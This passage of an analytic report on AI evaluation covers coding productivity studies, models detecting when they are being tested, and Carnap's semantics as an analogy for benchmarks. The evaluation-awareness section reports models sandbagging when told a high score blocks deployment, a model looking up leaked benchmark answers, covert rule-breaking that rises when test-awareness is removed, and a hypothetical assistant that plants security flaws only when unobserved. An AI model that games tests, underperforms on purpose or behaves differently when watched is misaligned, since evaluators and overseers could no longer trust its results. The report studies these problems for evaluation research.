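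METR doesn't trust these numbers much. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. The trial therefore probably missed the people and tasks that AI helped most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long each task took. METR believes AI probably sped up developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but it can't say by how much.

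### More code but few more releases

Studies of company records avoid the problem of developers who refuse to work without AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers had been opening an average of 21.2 pull requests a month, and by April 2026 they were opening 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

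Not all of this increase came from AI. When He et al. compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, they estimated that AI had raised output by 46%. Two other methods put the average effect of adopting AI at 14% and 18%, and neither result was statistically significant at the usual level. He et al. think these methods understate an effect that grows with use. They also describe their results as an upper bound on what a typical company could expect, because the company they studied was enthusiastic about AI and didn't limit spending on it.

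The company also changed how it checked its code over the same period. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. The share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. A merged pull request in 2026 had therefore often received less human scrutiny than one in early 2025, so counts of merged work from the two periods are not quite comparable.

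Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality. It doesn't rule out unnoticed faults or code that will be hard to maintain. He and colleagues also found no sign that developers had split their work into smaller pieces to reach the target, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the effect of AI tools through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The combined use of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone raised commits (saved sets of changes) by 180%, projects by 50% and releases by only 30%.

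The contrast between 180% and 30% is slightly unfair. Eastwood notes in *AI boosts worker productivity* that the researchers didn't calculate an effect on releases for agents that work alone, because these agents can't release software. Excluding those agents, commits rose 140%, still far more than 30%.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the work that people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. A simplified version of their model with one stage and equal weights shows the effect. If A is the amount of code, H is the human effort and both start at 1, output is:

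Q = (½ × A⁻³ + ½ × H⁻³)^(−1/3)

If the amount of code rises to 2.8 times its earlier level and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. With unlimited code, output would rise by only 26%. A better coding model would then add almost nothing to output unless it also reduced the work of reviewing and releasing code.

More software doesn't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues found that the number of new apps grew in most of the four marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase in any. The new apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet. The study also leaves out software that companies build for themselves, so any improvement there wouldn't appear in these figures.

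Chen and Stratton of Harvard found a similar pattern in records from more than 700 companies, according to UA.News' *AI agents increased code volume, not software releases*. After introducing coding agents, the companies produced 30% more lines of code and 23% more pull requests but didn't complete planned tasks at a significantly higher rate. Reviewers asked for changes almost twice as often, and TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that average review time rose from 7.03 to 10.48 days. He's company kept up with the extra code by reducing human review, while these companies mostly kept human review and waited longer.

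AI companies may be gaining more. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, notes that Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He argues that if a line of code is worth as much as before, coding agents alone have more than doubled what the company's researchers achieve, though some of his colleagues disagree. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long each contribution to OpenAI's public Codex repository would have taken without AI. The estimates added up to more than 24 hours on 8% of contributors' working days, up from 2% a year earlier. Epoch AI treats these estimates as an upper bound on the time saved, since without AI people would have built less or built something else.

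METR has also investigated Anthropic from the inside. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that METR concluded the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's contribution to research probably explained most of the change. This suggests that extra code can lead to real progress where the product is a better model. But the estimate relies on an index that combines benchmark scores, so a buyer can't use it to judge whether the newer models' patches are more likely to satisfy her reviewers.

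## When a model can tell a test from real use

A buyer could test a model on realistic tasks, in her own harness and with her own reviewers, and still reach the wrong conclusion if the model behaves differently when it detects a test. Suppose she wants to know whether a coding agent will use a password it finds but has no permission to use. She invents a company, writes tidy instructions and leaves a password in a new folder. In her real office, requests contain typos and come with years of file history and colleagues' half-finished work. The model could use any of these differences to distinguish the test from real use.

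*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. Researchers need to know whether a model can tell, whether it says so and whether its behaviour changes. Only a change in behaviour biases the result. Suppose the model breaks a rule at rate y₁ when it takes a task for a test and at rate y₀ when it takes the task for real. If it takes a share t of test tasks and a share d of real tasks for tests, and the tasks are otherwise alike, then:

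Rate in the test − rate in deployment = (t − d) × (y₁ − y₀)

Suppose a model suspects it is being tested in 80% of test tasks and 5% of real ones. If it breaks a rule 2% of the time when it suspects a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't, it will break the rule in 3.6% of test tasks and 9.6% of real ones. The gap disappears if the model behaves the same way whether or not it suspects a test, or if it suspects a test equally often in both kinds of task.

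The second condition explains why some cues do no harm. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. A test can include an odd request and still be representative if the request would also make the model suspicious in real use. An invented company with no past emails, however, is a cue found only in the test.

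### Tendencies and abilities

A model's ability to tell a test from real use matters most for claims about what the model tends to do. If an agent suspects a test, that can change how often it chooses to use a forbidden password. But recognising a SWE-bench task doesn't by itself help a model fix a bug in Sphinx. If the model tries equally hard in tests and in real use, its score still reflects what it can do under the benchmark's conditions.

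A benchmark score can misstate a model's ability if the model exploits the test. According to The Hans India's *Claude AI Learns to Outsmart Its Own Tests, Raising Fresh Ethics Questions*, Claude Opus 4.6 recognised BrowseComp, a benchmark of hard-to-find facts, and looked up its answers. Anthropic later found more such cases and lowered the model's best single-agent score from 83.97% to 83.73%. It also removed the leaked answers and reran 11 problems from a multi-agent version, and the system still solved eight. Such cases are troubling, but here they barely changed the estimate of the model's ability.

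The other danger is *sandbagging*, or underperforming on purpose. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes a test in which researchers told OpenAI's o3 that a high score would block its deployment. The released model underperformed in 10.8% of runs. The researchers created this incentive deliberately, so the figure doesn't show how often o3 underperforms on ordinary benchmarks.

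Recognising a test can also stop a model from sandbagging. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a case in which Claude 3.7 planned to give wrong answers on a biology test, then decided that the real test was probably one of ethics and answered correctly. Sandbagging is most worrying when a regulator wants to show that a model *cannot* do something dangerous, because a low score is the main evidence.

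### How well models recognise tests

Researchers usually measure recognition by showing a model a conversation transcript and asking whether it came from a test or from deployment. Needham and colleagues did this in 2025 with nine leading models and 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) report in *EvalDetectBench* that the highest AUROC was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents. AUROC is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

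Li and colleagues then tested 12 models on 746 newer transcripts. They asked each model up to five questions about a transcript, such as whether a slightly wrong answer would have harmed anyone. If four of a model's five answers pointed to a test, the transcript scored 0.8. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The 0.89 isn't evidence of progress since 2025, though, because both the transcripts and the questions had changed.

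The method can also distort comparisons between models. Every model in one experiment rated conversations written by Claude Opus 4.5 as the most like real use, so results may depend on which company's model the real conversations come from. The wording of the question also matters. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about the motivation behind SWE-bench tasks, it almost never classed them as tests, but it usually did when asked where the tasks came from. Both answers are reasonable, since SWE-bench presents real faults in an artificial setting.

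Li and colleagues treat these results as an upper limit on t, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. This assumes the model answers honestly, which nobody has tested.

### What models say and what they leave unsaid

A model's unprompted remarks give a lower limit on how often it considers that it might be in a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour, published figures from an experimental training run from o3's development. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to improve the model's abilities before any safety training. The researchers also gave the model *alignment tests*, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. In its written reasoning, o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test in 2% of cases early in the run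 and in 20.6% by the end.

Schoen and Nitishinskaya found no such remarks on capability tests, so the model wasn't calling every test an alignment test. They also looked for *metagaming*, a broader category that includes any reasoning about grading or oversight from outside the task's story. Metagaming increased on both kinds of test, even where the model's reasoning didn't get longer. Yet in many of the alignment tests, the rate of misaligned actions rose or stayed about as high, so more metagaming didn't reliably make the model behave better.

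A fall in a model's remarks about being tested is hard to interpret. In a test of whether o3 would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% of runs to 2.7% between the end of the experimental run and release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. The model may have learned to behave well for the right reasons, or it may have stopped writing down its thoughts about the test. The scoring instructions in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) count a remark made in any branch of a conversation, because a model may not state its suspicions in the others.

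Developers can check a model's internal activity for signs that it suspects a test but doesn't say so. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model showed internal signs of awareness without mentioning it in 6.5% of turns in behavioural tests, and mentioned it in 1.1%. Another 9.4% were unclear. Counting only the model's remarks would therefore have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected.

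The newest figures come from system cards, the documents in which developers describe a model's tests and results. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares Anthropic's results from a combined review of transcripts and internal activity:

| Model | Transcripts in which suspicion of a test was linked to a choice |
|---|---|
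| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The 43% isn't directly comparable with the earlier 20.6%, which counted only what a model wrote. It also measures more than recognition, because a transcript counts only if the reviewers connect the model's suspicion to something it did. cheema complains that Anthropic doesn't report whether those actions made the model look better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't correct the safety results.

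OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, according to the system card quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that evaluation awareness also rose in Chinese models, from almost none to near American levels within months.

### Whether behaviour changes

The most direct evidence comes from experiments that change how much a model suspects it is being tested but keep the task the same. Apollo Research and OpenAI edited models' written reasoning during alignment tests. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), one of the researchers, says that covert misbehaviour increased when they removed remarks about being tested and decreased when they added them. The Decoder's *Study cautions that monitoring chains of thought soon may no longer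 ensure* reports that a training method from the same study reduced o3's covert actions, such as lying or secretly breaking rules, from 13.0% to 0.4%. Given the editing results, some of that reduction may have come from o3 recognising tests, and might not carry over to deployment.

Anthropic tried suppressing the internal activity associated with suspicion in Claude Opus 4.6. It reports, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.6*, that this modestly increased some misbehaviour, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, and had little effect on other tests. Anthropic also offers the less worrying explanation that checking whether a request is genuine may be part of how the model detects misuse, in which case it would do the same with real users.

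In a much simpler experiment, reported in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task with a tempting shortcut, telling the model that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the sentence and 7% with it. Its predecessor's rate hardly changed, from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work tentative, and it covers one task. A model may also behave differently when told it is being tested than when it works this out itself.

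Models don't always behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in a test of whether they respect warnings and in roughly similar programming work by real users. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that every model did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models mentioned a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test runs and in 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

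The purpose the models attributed to the test may explain this. They succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly identified it as a test of respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they identified it as a test of resisting malicious instructions hidden in their material, probably because they treated the warning as one of those instructions. Hsu and Arnesen didn't assign these interpretations at random, so the runs may have differed in other ways too. Their real cases also matched the test only approximately.

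The test was still useful for comparing models. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models with better scores also tended to do better in real use. A buyer could therefore learn something about which model respects warnings more often, but would have been misled about how often any of them does.

### Tests made from real conversations

One way to remove the cues is to build the test from real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take recent conversations with an older model, remove identifying details and choose a user's message at random. They delete everything after that message and have the new model write the next reply. An automatic grader then counts each kind of misbehaviour, which gives a forecast of how often it will occur after release. In the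 earlier notation, this method draws users and contexts from p(u, c), the mix found in practice, instead of having a designer invent them.

Williams and colleagues measured awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways:

| Sign of awareness | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| A separate copy of the model, when asked, classes the transcript as a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) | 0.018% |
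| The model's reasoning shows metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |

The separate copy took at most about 14% of the rebuilt conversations for tests, and its rates for them were within a factor of 2.6 of its rates for real ones. Some real conversations look like tests because users are trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

The forecasts were useful but uneven. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half between releases, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's existing tests on the same categories. But for GPT-5.4 it was no better overall than assuming no change. The worst error was for cases in which the model used the web browser as a calculator while presenting this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most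 of that error to differences between their test set-up and the live product.

Agents are harder to test this way. A coding agent may call tools hundreds of times, and each result depends on the state of files and services at the time. Letting an unreleased model work on live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to predict, so Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then showed GPT-5.4 a real session and an imitation and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the imitation 11.6% of the time at first. This rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, once the imitating model had the original session, the code, past tool responses and read-only access to some services.

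Other gaps remain even with perfect imitation:

- The conversations come from users of the old model, who may not yet ask for things that only the new one can do.
- The method tests one reply, so it doesn't show how the user would have responded or whether the advice would have helped.
- Rare failures may not appear. If one happens once in 10 million conversations, a sample of a million has only about a 10% chance of containing it.
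- The main study left out business customers, programming sessions and conversations with attached files.

Few people outside the developers have such records. When Williams and colleagues used WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. An outside auditor could use WildChat for a rough check on a chatbot, but the method hasn't been shown to work for agents.

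### Whether realism can keep pace

Williams and colleagues think much of the remaining error is an engineering problem. If they had reproduced the live set-up perfectly, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been about 2.5-fold instead of 21-fold. Other results are also encouraging. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam mentioned tests about as often in most of its safety evaluations as in deployment. And when OpenAI built tests from incidents involving its long-running agents, improvements on those tests led to safer behaviour in production.

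Hobbhahn is more pessimistic. He expects more capable models to become more aware that they are being tested, and worries that any remedy could hide this awareness without reducing it. OpenAI also accepts that a setting that looks real to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. The imitation tools fooled GPT-5.4 about half the time, but they may not fool its successors. Evaluators would have to repeat the comparison with each new model, and a finding of no difference would be only as convincing as the checker's ability to spot one, whether the checker is a model or a person.

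Kovařík and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a company thinks there is a 50% chance that its coding assistant has a tendency to plant security flaws. The company runs 1,000 tests and will release the assistant if it finds no flaws. If an assistant with this tendency planted flaws in 1% of tasks, in both tests and real use, a clean result would reduce the chance that the company's assistant had it to less than 1 in 20,000. But if such an assistant always recognised tests and planted no flaws in them, a clean result would leave the chance at 50%, however many tests the company ran.

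Perfectly realistic tests would not remove the risk either. An assistant that couldn't tell tests from real use and planted flaws in 0.1% of tasks would have a 37% chance of passing all 1,000 tests, and would then plant about ten flaws in 10,000 real tasks. Realistic tests would still help, because an assistant that planted flaws more often would be more likely to fail.

The other way to close the gap is to make behaviour depend less on suspicion, so that y₁ and y₀ are the same. cheema notes that Anthropic allows its models to point out a suspected test but encourages them to act as if the consequences may be real. To check whether this works, an evaluator could vary a model's suspicion on the same tasks and report how much its behaviour changes, as peralice did with a single sentence.

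## Carnap's case for studying language apart from its users

A test's results can change with the users, the surrounding software, the standard of judgement or whether the model detects that it is being tested. Every study leaves something out, so benchmark designers aren't necessarily wrong to omit these things. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap, in *Introduction to Semantics and Formalization of Logic*, argued that a logician may study a language without mentioning anyone who speaks it. He also explained where speakers are still needed, so his argument helps show which conclusions a benchmark without users can support.

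The first half of that volume, *Introduction to Semantics*, dates from 1942. Carnap had earlier tried to analyse the language of science purely through the form of its expressions. Brîncuș explains in *Carnap's Writings on Semantics* that Carnap had thought the usual way of giving meaning to logical symbols was inexact because it relied on ordinary language. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantics* dates his change of mind to about 1935, when the Polish logician Alfred Tarski persuaded him to accept meaning and reference as subjects for logic.

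### What an investigator may leave out

Whenever someone uses language, Carnap finds three things: a speaker, an expression, and what the speaker refers to, which he calls the *designatum*. When a German speaker says "Rhein", the expression is the word and the designatum is the river. All three are present every time, but an investigator needn't discuss them all. Carnap names three fields according to what the investigator refers to:

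| Field | What the investigator refers to | A question about "Chicago has a harbour" |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatics | The speaker and the expression, with or without the designatum | Who says this, and what for? |
| Semantics | The expression and the designatum | What would make it true? |
| Syntax | The expression alone | Do these words in this order form a sentence? |

Carnap takes the division from the philosopher Charles Morris, with one small change. Morris defined pragmatics as the study of relations between speakers and expressions, while Carnap also includes studies that bring in the designatum. His pragmatics is therefore very broad, covering the physiology of speech, the associations different people have with a word, the speaking habits of different age groups and social classes, and how scientists record experiments.

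### A language for three cities

To show what remains without the speaker, Carnap builds a tiny language. It has three names (a, b and c), two predicates (P and Q) and a pair of parentheses. A sentence is a predicate followed by a name in parentheses, so the language has six sentences. In his first version, each sentence has its own rule, as in a telegraph code:

- P(a) is true if and only if Chicago is large.
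- P(b) is true if and only if New York is large.
- P(c) is true if and only if Carmel is large.
- Q(a) is true if and only if Chicago has a harbour.
- Q(b) is true if and only if New York has a harbour.
- Q(c) is true if and only if Carmel has a harbour.

The second version gives each sign a designatum. The names a, b and c designate Chicago, New York and Carmel, P designates the property of being large, and Q designates the property of having a harbour. A single rule then makes each sentence true if and only if the named thing has the designated property. Q(c) is therefore true if and only if Carmel has a harbour, as in the first version.

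Both versions need six rules here. With n names and m predicates, the first needs n × m rules and the second needs n + m + 1, so a language with 100 names and 50 predicates would need 5,000 rules in the first version and 151 in the second. Carnap then adds signs for "not" and "or", which make the number of sentences infinite, so no list could cover them all, but general rules still can. He uses them to work out that "P(c) or not Q(a)" is true if and only if Carmel is large, or Chicago has no harbour, or both.

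The rules give the condition under which the sentence is true, but we can't tell from them whether that condition holds. To find out, Carnap says, we have to leave semantics and turn to geography. Carmel was a small town in 1942 and Chicago had a harbour, so the sentence was false.

Carnap insists that the rule "a designates Chicago" is part of a definition, although it looks like a report of how people use the letter. He has decided what a will stand for in this language, so a survey of English speakers couldn't prove him wrong.

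Carnap also separates truth from what people believe. An astronomer observes the moon to check the sentence "The moon has no atmosphere", or to check the claim that this sentence is true. A historian or psychologist observes astronomers to check the claim that scientists today regard the sentence as well confirmed. That claim belongs to pragmatics because it is about people. Similarly, an evaluator runs the hidden tests to see whether a patch passes, but asks the maintainers whether they would accept it.

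### The garden and the igloo

Carnap calls the study of such invented rules *pure semantics*. A logician may model the rules on English or make them up, and then works out what follows from them. Carnap compares this with a man who has a pentagonal garden. The garden may lead him to study pentagons, but his theorems about pentagons don't depend on it. If he has miscounted and the garden has six sides, his proofs are still sound, but they don't apply to his garden.

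*Descriptive semantics*, by contrast, is about a language that people speak, and it has to begin by observing those speakers. Carnap imagines a linguist studying an Inuit language that nobody has investigated before. She has to observe that speakers habitually use the word "igloo" when they intend to refer to a house before she can write that "igloo" means house. Her statement doesn't mention the speakers, and she can then compare the meanings of words without referring to the speakers. But her evidence was how they used the word, and if they began to use it for something else, her statement would be out of date. Carnap therefore counts descriptive semantics, strictly speaking, as part of pragmatics.

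*Meaning and Synonymy in Natural Languages* (Carnap, 1955), a later paper, describes how a linguist could collect such evidence. The linguist knows no German and studies one speaker, Karl, at one time. He finds out which things Karl is willing to call "Hund" (dog), which Karl refuses to call that, and which Karl can't decide about. The size of the undecided group shows how vague the word is for Karl. The linguist can then predict what Karl will say about things outside the region he has studied. He may be wrong because he or Karl has made a mistake about a case, or because the untested cases turn out differently.

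In the same paper, Carnap calls the study of natural languages essential for understanding how individuals behave and how cultures develop, so he doesn't regard speakers as unimportant. He gives constructed languages priority only for developing logic.

### What designers can stipulate

The comparison between Carnap's division and AI benchmarks may not have appeared in print before this report. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen applies Carnap's 1955 paper to language models. Carnap imagined giving a robot the definition of a concept and a description of a thing, then asking whether the thing falls under the concept. Allen proposes doing this with a language model to help philosophers revise concepts. He doesn't discuss whether benchmark scores support claims about deployment.

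A benchmark's scoring rule resembles the rules for the three cities. In SWE-bench, a task counts as resolved if and only if the patch passes every hidden test. This rule defines "resolved in SWE-bench", and we can derive some results from it without observing any programmer. For example, if the designers add a test to a task and keep the old ones, any patch that failed before will still fail, assuming that the tests always give the same result. The number of patches that pass, out of a fixed collection, therefore can't rise.

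The designers are free to choose a rule, but they can't make it match an ordinary idea by giving it a familiar name. Carnap accepts a definition of truth only if it meets a condition that he takes from Tarski. For every sentence in the language, a statement of this kind must follow from the definition: "Chicago is a city" is true if and only if Chicago is a city. A similar condition for SWE-bench would be that, for every patch x:

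x is resolved in SWE-bench if and only if x repairs the fault

The benchmark doesn't meet this condition. The pylint task can reject a correct patch, and METR's maintainers found patches that passed without resolving the issue. These findings show that the definition of "resolved" doesn't match what a buyer means by a repair, not that anyone misapplied it. Carnap could check his condition by reasoning from a definition, but here someone had to examine the patches. Carnap used the term *explication* for replacing a vague idea, such as "repairs the fault", with an exact one. The philosopher P. F. Strawson later criticised this method.

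### What someone has to observe

No definition can settle what a deployed system will do. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, gives an example from legal research. Vendors advertised their tools as free of invented material. They inferred this behaviour from the design, in which the tools look up sources before answering. But when Magesh and colleagues (2025) tested such tools, they found invented material on more than 17% of queries.

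Once a buyer has made her observations, she can leave the users out of her report, as the linguist does. Suppose she records 1,000 requests from her programmers and finds that the agent resolved 600. She can write, "This agent resolves 60% of our requests", without mentioning the programmers. In the earlier notation, 60% is her estimate of D(m), which averages over her users. If she hires 20 people who word their requests differently, D(m) may change even though the model hasn't.

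A benchmark score, S(m), has no variable for users either, but only because the written prompt u₀ took their place. A report that summarises results from actual users can therefore look the same as a report on a test without users, since neither mentions them. A reader can tell the two apart only by finding out how the evaluators collected the results.

### A score is also an observation

Carnap's defence of pure semantics applies to a benchmark's scoring rule but not to its scores. Carnap compares pure semantics to mathematical geometry and descriptive semantics to physical geometry. The scoring rule is like the formula for the area of a garden, and a score is like the area of a particular garden, which someone has to measure the sides to find. Similarly, someone has to run a model to get a score, and the result can differ next time, as Liu and Han found when they reran the same coding harness.

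Three similar-sounding statements therefore need different support. "A patch that fails one test is unresolved" is true by definition. "This model resolved 80% of the tasks in this harness" requires a test run, and "This model will resolve 80% of our requests" requires evidence about the office where people will use it. Being free to lay down rules doesn't help establish either of the last two statements.

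A benchmark may not leave out the speaker in Carnap's sense. He describes the speaker as an organism, usually a human being, that produces an expression to refer to something. A language model isn't an organism, and philosophers disagree about whether its words refer to anything. But it produces the expressions that a benchmark scores, and Carnap's robot example suggests he was willing to study a machine's use of words. If the model counts as a speaker, running a benchmark is a kind of pragmatics, closer to questioning Karl than to writing rules about Chicago.

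In that case, a benchmark leaves out the other person in the conversation. Carnap's three-part scheme includes a speaker but has no separate category for a listener, who can misunderstand, ask again or ignore what she hears. The scheme can classify a study of one patient's message or one chatbot's reply, but it gives no guidance on how the two affect each other, and much of the loss in Bean's medical trial occurred in that interaction.

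### Two descriptions that fit the same results

Karl's answers can fit more than one interpretation, and benchmark users share this problem. Carnap imagines one linguist who translates the German word "Pferd" as "horse" and another who translates it as "horse or unicorn". Since there are no unicorns, both translations fit everything Karl says about real animals. The philosopher W. V. Quine seemed to hold that choosing between such translations isn't a question of fact. Carnap replies that the linguist can describe a unicorn to Karl, or show him a picture of one, and ask whether he would call it a "Pferd". Karl's answer is evidence for one translation over the other.

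A high score on SWE-bench likewise fits at least two descriptions of a model. Either it can repair faults, or it can repair them only when the issue text is detailed. Tasks with detailed issue text can't show which description is right, but a request such as "The parameter headings look broken, please fix" can. Carnap's method would be to give the model that request. Kim and colleagues did something similar when they reworded benchmark tasks to resemble real requests.

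Reynolds finds the same problem in legal benchmarks, drawing on the philosopher Nelson Goodman instead of Carnap. Good results may show that a model can reason about law in general, or only that it can answer questions when the test supplies the relevant text. Both descriptions can fit every test result, but they imply different results when a lawyer asks for a memo that cites current law.

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, are less optimistic than Carnap about what extra cases can settle. They use an example from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who imagined someone who has never added a number as large as 57. This person's past sums fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an operation called "quus":

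x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise

The sum of 68 and 57 would distinguish addition from quus, because addition gives 125 and quus gives 5. But another version of quus could differ from addition only above 1,000, and there could always be another with a higher threshold. Barman and colleagues conclude that no finite set of results shows that a model has learned the general rule, and they describe a benchmark as "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". They also report a practical version of the problem, in which models that added almost perfectly at the lengths they had seen in training failed on longer numbers.

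The disagreement matters less to a buyer than to a philosopher, because the buyer only has to rule out rival descriptions of the model that imply different results on the requests her staff are likely to make. Testing the model on a few dozen vague requests from her own office could rule out the most important one. A regulator has a harder task, because users may make requests that nobody has thought to test.

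### Requests and intentions

Carnap limits his 1942 study to declarative sentences, such as "Carmel is large", and sets aside questions and commands, on which he notes logicians had done little work. People often ask AI systems questions or give them instructions, and an instruction such as "please fix" is neither true nor false. Weissweiler, Mahowald and Goldberg (2025), in *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules*, make the related point that formal logic has no natural way to represent commands, questions or wishes.

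A designer can avoid part of this problem by stating when someone has fulfilled a request instead of when a sentence is true. "Close the window" is fulfilled if and only if the window ends up closed. Hidden tests work in much the same way, and they suit requests that describe the desired result completely.

They suit a vague request less well. The programmer who writes "please fix" may want a quick change to one page of the manual or a repair to the Sphinx extension for every manual the company publishes. Carnap's linguist can stop mentioning speakers once she has established what "igloo" means, because the speakers share a settled habit of using the word for houses. Programmers have no settled habit that determines what "please fix" covers, so leaving out the person who wrote it removes information the agent needs. A designer can still write a test for one of the two results, but the test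 then depends on the designer's choice rather than on what the programmer wanted.

Declarative sentences can depend on the speaker's purpose too. Weissweiler and colleagues give the example "The Persian cat is on the rug". If the speaker only wants to help someone find the cat, she isn't claiming that it is purebred or that all of it is on the rug. They argue that tests of language models rely too heavily on strict rules of grammar and logic, which people don't follow in ordinary conversation. They accept that such rules are crucial in mathematics and programming languages. A benchmark designer therefore has better grounds for deciding in advance what counts as a program's correct output than for deciding what a person meant by asking for the program.

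In his 1955 paper, Carnap also sets aside emphasis and emotional associations. He accepts that these can matter a great deal to a listener, but considers only what bears on whether a sentence is true. Similarly, a medical grader that checks only whether a reply names the right illness gives full marks both to a reply that puts the illness first and to one that lists it after four others. A worried patient may act on the first reply and overlook the answer in the second.

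## Objections to Carnap's abstraction and what they mean for tests

Carnap's rules specify when "Carmel is large" is true without mentioning who says it. This is harder to do for "I am hungry", which can be true when John says it and false when Mary says it a moment later. If the truth of most of what people say depends on the speaker in this way, leaving out the speaker is a more serious omission than Carnap's example of three cities suggests. The same may be true of leaving out the user of an AI system.

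### Sentences that need a speaker, a place and a time

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a follower of Carnap, called sentences like "I am hungry" *indexical*. In "Indexical Expressions" (1954), he guessed that they make up more than 90% of the declarative sentences people produce. "Ice floats on water" is an exception because it expresses the same claim wherever anyone says it.

Carnap knew that some expressions depend for their meaning on who is speaking, where and when. Recanati (2002), in *Relativized propositions*, quotes a 1937 passage in which Carnap says he is dealing only with languages that have no such expressions. Carnap also explains how to remove them, by adding the person, place and time. "I am hungry" becomes "John is hungry at noon on 23 November 2019", which is true or false no matter who says it. Bar-Hillel accepted that this could always be done without losing information, though he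 expected it to be very difficult in practice.

A SWE-bench task resembles a sentence whose context has been written into it. When a programmer says "The parameter headings look broken", she means the headings in her copy of the manual today. The benchmark's issue text spells out such details, so a model can work on the fault years later without knowing who reported it.

The longer sentence can still lose something. Bar-Hillel pointed out that people can use it in place of the original only if they know who is speaking and what time it is. Recanati imagines that John wrongly believes he is Peter. John may then say "I am hungry" and deny that John is hungry, although both sentences are true under the same conditions. The philosopher Arthur Prior gave the example "Thank goodness that's over", which no sentence with a date in it can replace.

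Nelson Goodman argued that "L'Angleterre" is a good translation of "England" even though we need outside knowledge to recognise it as one. He is right if we only want two sentences with the same truth conditions. But John has to act on what he hears, and if someone tells him that John's dinner is ready, he won't go to the table unless he knows that he is John. According to Recanati, most philosophers now reject the idea that we can always replace indexical sentences without loss.

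The same thing can happen to someone who reads a detailed report of test results. Suppose a company says that its chatbot gives good advice in 95% of cases of sudden, severe headache and 60% of milder cases. The student who fell ill at the cinema thinks he has an ordinary headache, so he looks at the 60% figure when the 95% figure applies to him. Detailed results are most useful to a reader who can tell which of them apply to him, such as a hospital with records of its patients.

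### Kaplan's rule for "I am here now"

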